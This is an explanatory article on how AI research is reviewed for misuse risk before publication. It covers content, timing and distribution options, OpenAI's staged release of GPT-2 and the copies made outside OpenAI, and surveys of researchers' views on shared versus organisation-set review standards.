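# Shared or organisation-set rules for reviewing AI research before publication

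## What publication review is and what could be standardised

Publication review in artificial intelligence is a check, before research is made public, on whether releasing it could cause harm and, if so, what form the release should take. "Publication" here includes more than journal articles, because much AI research never appears in a journal. For example, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) covers journal and conference papers, preprints (papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review), blog posts and open-source code. This white paper comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil-society groups.

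A hypothetical laboratory has trained a video-synthesis model that uses one photograph and a minute of recorded speech to produce a film of that person saying whatever the user types. A studio could use it to dub its actors into other languages, but a swindler could also use it to video-call a pensioner as her grandson. The laboratory needs a rule for deciding whether to publish everything, some of it or nothing. If the laboratory writes that rule, runs the procedure and makes the decision itself, this is organisation-set review. If many organisations follow the same rules, they have a shared standard.

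In practice, laboratories have mostly decided for themselves what to publish. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes Google's public position in 2019, which was that it generally shares its research but first reviews the potential for abuse. Its reviewers weigh the scale of the benefit against the downside, and consider how unusual the work is and what could reduce the harm. In the same year, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 on its own judgement. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods. The companies had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, but cited no written rule for the choice.

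### What reviewers look for

A critic could object to the video model on several grounds, only some of which fall under publication review. The Partnership on AI distinguishes three. Research integrity covers honest and transparent reporting, such as whether the laboratory measured the realism of its films properly and whether another team could get the same numbers. Research ethics covers the conduct of the work, such as whether the people whose faces appear in the training data agreed to it and whether the laboratory treated the workers who labelled the data decently. Downstream consequences are the ultimate effects on society, usually after somebody applies the research. They include second- and third-order effects, some of which require no misuse of the model. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives the example of Gabon, where allegations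 that a video was fake were used to justify a coup. The allegations were believable simply because the technology existed.

Publication review assesses the possible consequences of publishing research. A paper can report its results honestly, use data from people who consented, and still provide a tool for fraud. University ethics committees (called institutional review boards in the United States) might not catch this, because their job is to protect study participants and they generally review studies before the research begins.

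The categories overlap and can conflict. Releasing code counts as good practice under research integrity because other teams need it to reproduce a result, but withholding it is one of the first things a publication reviewer is likely to suggest.

### Why the field publishes openly

Proposals to withhold AI research conflict with a strong norm of openness, the practice of making papers, code, data and trained models available to anyone. *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001) announced that forty people had resigned from the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal*, and much of the field came to prefer a free journal. When the publisher of *Nature* planned a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, more than 2,000 researchers pledged not to submit to, review for or edit it, according to The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access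 academic journal* (2018). Conferences later addressed code as well. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) records that ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, adopted an explicit policy on code submission in 2019.

Much of this spread through the field without anyone requiring it or writing a standard. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences, and found that the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The share grew by about 4.2 percentage points a year before the first of these conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and by about 5.8 points a year afterwards. The checklists may have helped, but they did not start the rise.

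The most recent counts suggest that researchers are releasing code less often. For *Position* (2026), Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet used a program to download the code behind papers at five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. At NeurIPS, the largest of the five, the share of papers with training code available fell from 47% in 2024 to 36% in 2025. Some of that drop may come from the method, because the program failed to copy 2,067 of the NeurIPS repositories it identified for 2025, compared with 858 for 2024. But the share also fell at the other four conferences, though by only about one percentage point at ICML. The decline may have little to do with safety. The reasons Hicsonmez and colleagues list for missing code include lack of time to tidy it up, the developer's departure, and a company's wish to slow its competitors.

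One argument for open research is fairness, because openness spreads the benefits beyond the laboratory that did the work. Another is progress, because other scientists can criticise the work and build on it. For dangerous research in particular, the Partnership on AI adds that people who want to build defences need to see what they are defending against.

Those who want exceptions to openness point to misuse. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone cited criminals who had used synthetic voices to steal money and people who had used face-swapping software to harass journalists. The 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI includes a prudence principle that favours restricting access when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. But under its democratic participation principle, AI research "should remain open and accessible to all." Neither principle provides a way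 to settle a case that falls under both.

Authors left to settle such cases alone often do very little. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, where the potential for harm is obvious. It found that 57% of the papers acknowledge that the work has both good and bad uses, and 15% report a countermeasure. It also found that 43% came without code, but their authors did not give security as the reason, so an outsider cannot tell whether the code was left out because of caution, haste or commercial secrecy.

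### Content, timing and distribution

Ovadya and Whittlestone split the decision about publishing research into three parts: what to release (content), when (timing), and to whom (distribution). Arguments about withholding research tend to assume that a laboratory either publishes or does not. The table shows the main options Ovadya and Whittlestone list, with one possible plan for the video model.

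| Choice | Main options | A plan for the video model |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A system ready to run; source code; training data; model weights; a paper, in more or less detail | A paper and a web tool, without code or weights |
| Timing | At once; on a set date; after regular reassessment; after an outside event; in stages | A low-resolution version now, the full version after a review in six months |
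| Distribution | Anyone; people who apply; people or bodies with an approved safety level; a trusted circle of research groups | The web tool for anyone, the weights for researchers who build detectors of fake video |

The material released determines how much skill a wrongdoer needs. With a finished application, someone who cannot program can make a fake. Code, data and weights help a person with some technical ability but no research team. Even an announcement alone may do harm by alerting fraudsters who had never thought of using video calls. Ovadya and Whittlestone call these product, data and attention hazards, and warn that the remedies can conflict, because the publicity that gives criminals an idea may also prompt telephone companies and video platforms to prepare.

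Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, deserve particular care because whoever has them can run and alter the model. A laboratory that offers a video-generation model through its own web tool can watermark every video, require the consent of the person shown, and limit how many videos each user makes. Someone with the weights can try to remove these safeguards. Access to the weights is also very hard to take back once given, which Ovadya and Whittlestone compare to a ratchet.

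Delaying publication helps only if somebody uses the time. For the video model, other researchers might spend six months building detectors. In staged release, the laboratory puts out a weaker version first and watches how people use it before releasing more. The laboratory could also wait for an outside event, most obviously another group's publication of a similar model, after which secrecy protects very little. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a weakness tells those who can fix it before telling the public. This is awkward for fake video because the weakness it exploits is in human perception, as the Partnership on AI observed, so there is no manufacturer to notify.

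*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) illustrates these choices. Researchers at a Canadian university studied malicious software that uses AI agents to adapt as it spreads. They left some operational details out of the manuscript and told the Government of Canada about their results. Their university began setting up a process for qualified researchers to apply for access for defensive work, subject to vetting and a usage agreement.

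Even a careful laboratory makes these choices only about its own work. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that each look harmless become dangerous when combined. For example, one group might release a model that animates faces without producing speech while another releases a voice-cloning tool, and each could pass its own laboratory's review.

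### What could be standardised

"Standardising" publication review can mean at least three things, some of which require a laboratory to give up much more than others.

Organisations might share criteria, a list of what reviewers look for. The Partnership on AI suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, similar to biosafety levels in biology, and listed some factors that might raise a project's level. These include techniques that make an activity vastly more scalable, research that involves protected characteristics, and research that enables the impersonation of humans. The video model clearly meets the last criterion. Every laboratory using the list would have to give such a model extra scrutiny, but would still decide for itself whether to release it.

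A shared procedure sets the steps reviewers follow, but two conferences using the same procedure could still reach different conclusions about the same paper. In the same white paper, the Partnership on AI recommended that conferences and journals set up a separate review for papers that are good enough to accept but appear to carry a significant risk. Experts from several disciplines would look for a way to publish the work in some form, for example by cutting certain passages or giving the code only to vetted people.

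The most demanding version is a shared decision-maker. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes requiring high-risk organisations and researchers to submit their results to a verification authority before publication. The authority would check that the work was not restricted research, possibly using automated classifiers to save time. The proposal draws on precedents in the US Atomic Energy Act, under which information on nuclear weapons design is secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which allows the government to block publication of patent applications that bear on national security. Under such a scheme, the laboratory with the video model might keep its internal review, but it would no longer make the final decision on publication.

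Organisations can share any one of these without sharing the others. Suppose two companies build similar video models and use the same list of risk factors. Both note that their models can impersonate people. One judges that detectors are good enough and releases the weights, while the other restricts access to its web tool. The public then has the weights despite the shared criteria. A shared decision-maker would prevent that outcome, but it could also rule case by case without published criteria, leaving laboratories with little idea in advance of what they would be allowed to publish.

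Separate rules can also conflict, which can harm authors even when each body follows its own policy. The Partnership on AI imagines a team that decides it would be irresponsible to publish its training data, and then has its paper rejected because the conference requires authors to make all data public.

Whittlestone and Ovadya put the whole subject into five questions that the AI community would need to answer:

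1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Which circumstances call for which option?
3. What process should govern the decision?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who or what should manage all this, and pay for it?

Content, timing and distribution are one answer to the first question. Shared criteria would give every organisation the same answer to the second question, about which factors count. A shared procedure would do the same for the third, and a shared decision-maker would settle most of the fourth. Google's 2019 statement mainly addresses the second question. It gives the factors but does not specify who weighs them.

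Release to selected people depends on the fifth question, because somebody has to check that the person asking for the video model's weights builds detectors. In 2019, according to Ovadya and Whittlestone, researchers who shared sensitive models on request were doing these checks themselves, often by looking applicants up on Google.

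## GPT-2: one laboratory sets its own rule

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and said it would not release the full version. This became the best-known early case of an AI organisation setting its own review rules. OpenAI chose which risks to consider, assessed them itself and decided when to release more.

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages collected from links that Reddit users had rated well. The model could continue a sentence or two for several paragraphs in the same style. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable. The model also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

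OpenAI had trained four versions of GPT-2 with different numbers of parameters, the values adjusted during training. It released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the three larger models (the largest had 1.5 billion parameters), the training code and the dataset. It said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

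In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could build a similar model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what such models might do.

Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, based partly on interviews with OpenAI staff, describes how the company came to withhold the model. Staff tried out the model as it improved during 2018 and grew uneasy. One senior member remembered people saying that OpenAI should not release it before the US midterm elections that November. The same person said that withholding it was also "a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the habit of publishing everything. Then in January 2019 Google researchers mentioned long, realistic articles as a possible use of their own work, and OpenAI's staff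 wanted to frame the subject before somebody else did. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement alone how much each of these reasons counted.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI worked out its rule as it went along. In its February announcement, it gave no timetable and promised only to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. In May, it released a second model and began to call its approach "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's original stance.

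| Date in 2019 | Largest GPT-2 model available to anyone | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report, a template agreement for sharing models with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

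In May, OpenAI listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model, how soon others would publish something similar, any signs of misuse, and the demand for beneficial uses. It did not say how much each factor counted or what finding would have stopped the next release. By November other groups had trained larger models than GPT-2, so withholding it offered less protection, but OpenAI kept to its staged release to give the field a complete test case.

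### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect generated text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the project's main report, gives the terms. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and could not publish without OpenAI's approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI therefore reviewed other institutions' publications as well as its own.

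This arrangement gave the developer power over the people studying its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors wouldn't have to fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

#### Did readers believe the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch began by testing stories that a person had chosen from the model's better outputs. In one group of readers, 72% found such stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI reported in August that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models. It released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post.

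Their second study, in October, left out the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

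| Model | Mean credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the largest, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public and the larger one seemed to add little.

That is reasonable, but the study used a single news story, and a propagandist would choose the best outputs rather than the average ones. The largest model did somewhat better on that measure: 19 of its 200 readers gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next-largest model. Judging each release against the one before is also a weak test, because if the steps are small enough, every release will look harmless, including the most capable.

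Many readers who noticed errors in a story still rated it as credible because it seemed plausible. Some suspected "fake news", but no one wrote that a machine might be the author.

#### Could software detect it?

OpenAI's first detector used only the words and pairs of words in a text. It was tested on an even mix of human and machine writing, so guessing would have been right half the time. When GPT-2 could use any possible next word, the detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 was limited to the 40 most likely next words, the figures rose to 97% and 93%.

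The stronger detector, released in November, adapted another language model, RoBERTa, and identified text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI did not think this was accurate enough for use on its own, and had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. Such high accuracy is needed because most writing on a large website is legitimate. If a detector with 95% accuracy made mistakes equally often on human and machine text, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people.

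GPT-2's text became harder to detect when the model was adapted. The Middlebury team trained copies of it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and these soon produced text that fitted each ideology. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of the machine-written text, but it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. Even a few flagged posts from one account would therefore have been grounds for suspicion.

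#### Did anyone misuse it?

OpenAI watched websites and forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that they were writing the code to do it. This discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of it. Ovadya and Whittlestone warned of this kind of attention hazard in the same year.

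In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is better evidence about amateurs than about professionals, because states and sophisticated criminal groups are hard to observe, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They also noted that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring is also not enough to establish whether the delay prevented any misuse. People may have left the small models alone because the models were too weak to be useful, or because the technology did not interest them.

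### Copies made outside OpenAI

Staged release could delay access to a model like GPT-2 only until someone else published one. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated its work. OpenAI found these conversations awkward because they concerned unpublished systems and it often did not know whom to ask.

The most influential alternative was Grover, a fake news generator that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built to study defences. They built it in about two months and published it in late May. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only limited access to GPT-2, without the weights or the freedom to change how the model picked its words. Text produced in a fixed way is easier to detect, so researchers who test on it learn little about detecting text from an opponent who varies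 the method. OpenAI's published samples could not fully solve this problem either.

The Grover team withheld its largest generator from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email. It published smaller generators, detectors of every size and the training code. The largest detector recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy, which the team took as a reason to share strong generators with people building defences. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also enables misuse, and that any detector can be evaded. Zellers (2019) suggested in *Why We Released Grover* that reviewers might one day vote on whether to make a trained model public.

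In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the work had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. He told Shevlane that the free use of Google's computers, which the company had given him, was worth about $43,000.

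OpenAI staff called Leahy within a day or so and explained their concerns, but he still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, then made a different argument, that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm but the field needed to get used to caution before it built something dangerous. Leahy agreed and withheld the model. He wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that researchers should be able to delay a release without fear of ridicule.

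Leahy's decision had little practical effect. His own tests, described in *Addendum*, suggested that his copy wrote no better than the smallest GPT-2, although he thought it might save somebody time in building a stronger one. He had also already published his code.

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, two master's students at Brown University did publish a full-sized copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 of computing time. Google again provided the computers. The students had no previous experience with language models, and argued that many others could therefore do the same, including people with bad intentions. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2, by their measurements.

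They built the copy by modifying Grover's code. Like OpenAI, the Grover team had held back its largest model, but its code helped others produce the kind of model both groups were withholding. This is close to the composition problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone described.

In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users specify the style of the text. Its researchers had discussed the release with the Partnership on AI but not with OpenAI's policy team. The Grover team then released its largest generator too, reasoning that similar models were now public. A senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that these models contributed to the decision to release the full GPT-2 in November.

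Other companies followed OpenAI's lead, for reasons that had little to do with its risk assessment. Hugging Face, which makes language software, said in May that it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that doing otherwise would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed. AI21, an Israeli company, thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but held back its larger model out of respect for colleagues. The chip-maker NVIDIA published code for training a much larger model but did not release the weights, which the senior OpenAI member attributed to fear of bad publicity.

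Shevlane estimates that staged release delayed the point at which a malicious person could download something like the full GPT-2 by four to seven months, and calls it a partial success. OpenAI had no authority over university researchers, or over Google, which supplied computing power for all these copies. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted to show that its chips were a convenient way to train such models. Any laboratory that sets its own rule faces the question of how much a delay is worth when rivals are close behind.

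### The dispute over the decision

Critics such as the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton saw the withholding as either futile or a bid for publicity. In a blog post that Shevlane quotes, one critic asked what it could achieve when the work was "straight down the middle of the mainstream NLP research" (NLP is natural language processing, the study of language by computer). The law professor Crootof (2019) recorded in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that others said OpenAI had betrayed its mission and should rename itself "ClosedAI". Some researchers were annoyed that journalists had tried the model before they could.

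Critics who called the withholding futile were partly right, since copies appeared within months, one of them made by students. But OpenAI had predicted this and had claimed only to be gaining time, so the copies do not show that the delay was worthless. Whether OpenAI was seeking publicity is harder to settle. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly call its model newly dangerous without also claiming a scientific advance, so a sincere warning and a boast can look the same. To guard against pretexts, Crootof proposed that laboratories explain what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge. OpenAI did much of this, but it did not mention that it also wanted to make a symbolic point.

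OpenAI's defenders said the aim was to rehearse. The senior member told Shevlane that publication rules would matter a great deal in five years, and that the field would not be ready unless it started changing them while the idea still seemed "like a big joke". This defence holds even if GPT-2 was not dangerous, provided the rehearsal taught people something they could use later. The results were mixed. The episode prompted a dinner on publication rules with the Partnership on AI, and several companies became more careful with similar models. But Solaiman and colleagues still saw an "urgent need" for principled ways to make such decisions. Another laboratory could copy OpenAI's steps, but it would have had to devise its own test for when to take them. Solaiman and colleagues also concluded that no standard approach to sharing models with partners would work, because each agreement had required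 detailed negotiation.

Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. He compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison noted that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

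### OpenAI's releases since 2019

Other organisations continued to use staged release, though a leak could end even a carefully planned process at once. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI itself moved away from releasing weights in stages. In 2020 it offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online service: users sent text to OpenAI's computers and got text back. The company could watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Shevlane found that the service also made it easier to bring in outside researchers. With GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI stopped describing its most advanced models in detail. Its technical report omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and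 safety as reasons.

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2, but kept its most capable systems available only through its own service. In December 2026 it withheld its methods in the case of the cryptographic weaknesses, whereas for GPT-2 it had published a paper on its method and withheld the weights.

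## What reviewers agree and disagree on: the 2019 simulation and researcher survey

In early March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the company and the Partnership on AI invited members of the AI community to a dinner to practise reviewing research before publication. In groups, the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company and discussed whether it should publish an imaginary advance, made up of a research paper, code, training data and a trained model. The imaginary advances included a breakthrough in video synthesis, a system that automatically finds software vulnerabilities, and models for conversation and reading comprehension. A Partnership on AI working group on the social influence of AI ran the same exercise at one of its meetings.

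*When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) reports the considerations that several participants raised and the results of a short poll. It does not report which inventions the panels would have published, so it shows what reviewers think about but not whether two panels given the same invention would have agreed.

### The review parameters

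Many of the factors that reviewers weigh, called review parameters, concern possible misuse and what the public would lose if the company waited. The table lists these parameters, and its last column applies them to an invented program that, like the one in the exercise, reads source code and finds flaws an attacker could exploit. The answers in that column are illustrations and do not come from the panels.

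| Parameter | Question for the reviewer | Possible answer for the flaw-finding program |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and severity | How likely and how serious is malicious use? | Fairly likely, since criminals already look for such flaws, and serious if the software is widely used |
| Resources required | What would a wrongdoer need? | Little with the code and weights, a research team with only the paper |
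| Type of actor | Would misuse come from central institutions or from individuals? | Both |
| Mitigation | How effectively can anyone counter the misuse? | Quite well, if repairs come before attacks |
| Cost of delay | What opportunities does a later release lose? | Small firms cannot check their own software in the meantime |
| Separability | How far can good uses be kept apart from bad ones? | Not far, because defenders and attackers want the same search |

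The resources needed for misuse affect which types of actor reviewers have to consider. If misuse takes a large team and expensive computers, these are mainly governments and organised criminals, who might build the tool anyway. If one person with a laptop is enough, releasing the work adds many more people who could misuse it.

Whether a partial release would help depends partly on how easily harmful uses can be separated from legitimate ones. A company could run a conversational model on its own computers and refuse requests for fraudulent sales pitches while still allowing customer service. This works less well for the program that finds software flaws, because an honest user and a criminal would make the same request. The company would have to check who was asking, for example by requiring proof that the user maintains the software.

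Participants doubted that one organisation's review could keep a result from the public for good, because other laboratories were probably making similar progress. Leibowicz and colleagues suggested thinking in terms of delays of perhaps a few months or a few years, and asking what protection each delay would allow. Even a delay can be hard to maintain. Several participants said that large AI projects are difficult to keep secret, and that a possible news leak sometimes pushes an organisation to decide before it is ready.

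To judge what a delay would achieve, Leibowicz and colleagues asked how much time defenders need and whether a few central actors could do most of the defensive work if warned. Both questions come from coordinated disclosure in computer security. A delay suits the flaw-finding program on both counts, because its owner could run it on widely used software and send the results to the maintainers, who could repair the flaws before anyone else had the program. Leibowicz and colleagues noted that synthetic video fits the model less well, because the problem it poses is widespread and structural in a way that few security bugs are.

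Many participants wanted caution to start earlier, when researchers choose and design a project. Changing a project's direction is easier than suppressing its results, and an early warning gives defenders longer to prepare. If serious harm seems likely, a laboratory might do better not to start the project than to fund it and then withhold the work.

Some researchers already try to prevent misuse when they choose what to work on. For *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing and received 48 complete responses in 2022. The most common precaution against misuse, which 22.7% reported, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, but respondents did not describe how they recognised such tasks. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, this is difficult partly because much AI research develops general capabilities, whose uses are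 hard to foresee at the start.

### The poll of 20 researchers

After the dinner, 20 AI researchers answered a short survey about review norms. They split into three groups:

- Some felt that openness remains the best norm in almost all cases.
- Some believed that a review process before publication might be appropriate and useful.
- Some felt that researchers should share work within trusted groups.

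Leibowicz and colleagues also reported a consensus among the researchers that, "if the community chooses to restrict or reduce research openness", norms and review parameters should be standardised across the AI community rather than having organisations design their own review processes.

Because of that condition, a researcher who opposes all restriction can agree with the statement, just as someone who opposes a tax can still want everyone to pay the same rate if it is introduced. Such a researcher may even favour common rules because they would make it harder for a company to withhold a commercially valuable result by calling it dangerous. The poll is therefore evidence against organisation-set review as a way of restricting research, but not evidence that research should be restricted.

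Leibowicz and colleagues called their sample "unscientific", and with only 20 people, each answer accounts for five percentage points. They described all three groups as significant but published no percentages, so any of the three could have been the largest. They also didn't say whether "consensus" meant that everybody agreed or only that most people did. The respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject, since the poll followed an evening of discussing it.

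The three answers also overlap. Prior review is a way of making a decision, and sharing within trusted groups is one decision a review could reach. A researcher could reasonably want a review panel that sometimes restricts a model to trusted groups, but would have had to pick one of those two answers. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from the answers the survey offered.

The statement covers norms and parameters, so "standardised" clearly includes shared criteria. The contrast with organisations that design their own processes suggests a shared procedure as well. The most important gap is that the word doesn't specify who would make the decisions, so a researcher who wanted every company to use the same checklist and one who wanted an international board with a veto could both have agreed.

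A more recent proposal, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), shows how detailed a standard would have to be. It allows researchers to withhold hazardous findings only through a committee that includes the principal investigator, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one external expert in the subject. For the highest class of claims, the committee must be a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes. These requirements are meant to keep the exception from becoming "a cover for selective opacity". Because each restriction would get its own committee, the proposal would satisfy the 2019 consensus if that consensus calls only for a shared procedure, but not if it calls for a shared decision-maker.

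### A larger survey in the same year

A survey in September and October 2019 covered machine-learning researchers' views on the ethics and governance of AI. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (about 17%) responded. The sample is 26 times the size of the one in March, though people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

In the autumn, 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should review work before publication to assess potential harms. This suggests that review had wider support than the three-way split in the March poll implies, though the two questions differ. The March poll made researchers choose between review and openness, while the autumn question let them support review and still expect it to approve nearly everything.

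The survey also asked which parts of a piece of research must always be shared, and 84% of respondents said this of a high-level description of the methods, but only 22% said it of the trained model. The other 78% did not necessarily oppose releasing models, since they may have wanted to allow exceptions. This large gap matches OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in February. A shared standard that always required a description of methods but allowed exceptions for weights would have started with considerable support.

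The survey had no question about who should set the rules. "Research institutions should review" describes only who does the work, whether each institution sets its own criteria or all of them follow one code. The answers therefore neither confirm nor contradict the consensus from March.

Another part of the survey bears on who could hold a shared standard. Respondents rated how far they trusted various bodies to shape the development and use of AI in the public interest:

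| Level of trust | Bodies |
|---|---|
| High | International organisations, scientific organisations |
| Moderate | Most Western technology companies |
| Low | National militaries, Chinese technology companies, Facebook |

A scientific society or an international organisation would thus have been better placed than any single company to maintain a standard. The ratings are only indirect evidence of this, because trusting a body to guide AI in general is different from wanting it to rule on one's own paper. They also suggest that a standard for the whole field would be difficult to run, because it would have to include Chinese companies and Facebook and rely on them to apply it honestly, while many of the researchers following the same rules distrusted them.

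### Later surveys

Researchers have since asked experts about several related questions. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that invited 92 specialists to rate 50 practices for companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. The 51 respondents, about half of whom worked at such companies, used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

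| What the companies should do | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Review research internally for potential harms before publishing it | 1.7 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 1.3 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is sufficiently safe | 1.3 |
| Notify appropriate state actors before deploying powerful models | 0.9 |
| Let researchers from other laboratories scrutinise powerful models before deployment | 0.7 |
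| Notify other laboratories before deploying powerful models | 0.4 |

Internal review before publication was among the most widely accepted practices, with 98% in favour. Support was weaker for particular ways of limiting release, and weaker still for involving competitors. These results do not establish a preference for organisation-set review over shared rules. The item on internal review, like the 2019 question, does not specify where the criteria come from. The items about other laboratories concern the deployment of models, and a company can follow a shared rule without letting a competitor inspect anything.

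Schuett and colleagues suspected that respondents would have agreed less if the abstractly phrased items had specified exactly how to carry them out. They had also chosen experts in safety and governance, who are more likely than most machine-learning researchers to favour such measures. Participants at a workshop held alongside the survey named some obstacles to common practices. A company might accept lower profits for safety only if its competitors did the same, and cooperation between companies could raise antitrust problems.

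Schuett and colleagues offered a simple model in which organisations' own rules lead to shared ones. Companies first experiment with their own methods, good practices emerge, standards bodies write these down, and legislators may eventually turn the standards into law. This process requires companies to tell others what they tried, which internal review alone does not ensure.

Support for review in principle has not always led to action. In the 2022 survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77% of respondents called misuse somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent it. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support. These figures come from a small group, mostly in Europe and North America. They suggest that one modest use for a shared standard is to help researchers whose institutions have no working procedure.

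Even agreeing on terms can be hard. Kaffee and colleagues gave respondents a one-sentence definition of "dual use", the harmful use of something made for another purpose. Although 56% agreed with it, many found it too vague and wanted to know what counted as a "task" or as "harmful". People who share a checklist containing such words may interpret its questions differently.

Opinions still varied widely in October 2024, when van Miltenburg (2025) surveyed specialists in computer-generated text for *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*. Only 23 people replied, from a mailing list of between 400 and 500. One proposed open-sourcing as much as possible so that others could assess the work critically. Another proposal was to make authors submit their research proposals to ethics boards. Two respondents saw little point in the exercise, and one of them compared the technology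 to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink, all of which someone creative enough could use to do harm.

### Three kinds of belief behind the disagreement

Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that some well-informed people may oppose any restriction on principle because they treat openness as a fundamental value. In most cases, though, Whittlestone and Ovadya think the disagreement comes from more specific beliefs about risks, how effective restriction is, and future needs. They did not test this hypothesis with a survey.

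Reviewers' beliefs about risk concern both publishing and withholding research. Publishing may help criminals, while withholding may leave control over AI with a few wealthy research groups and countries. Two reviewers can agree about the danger of publishing but disagree about the danger of withholding.

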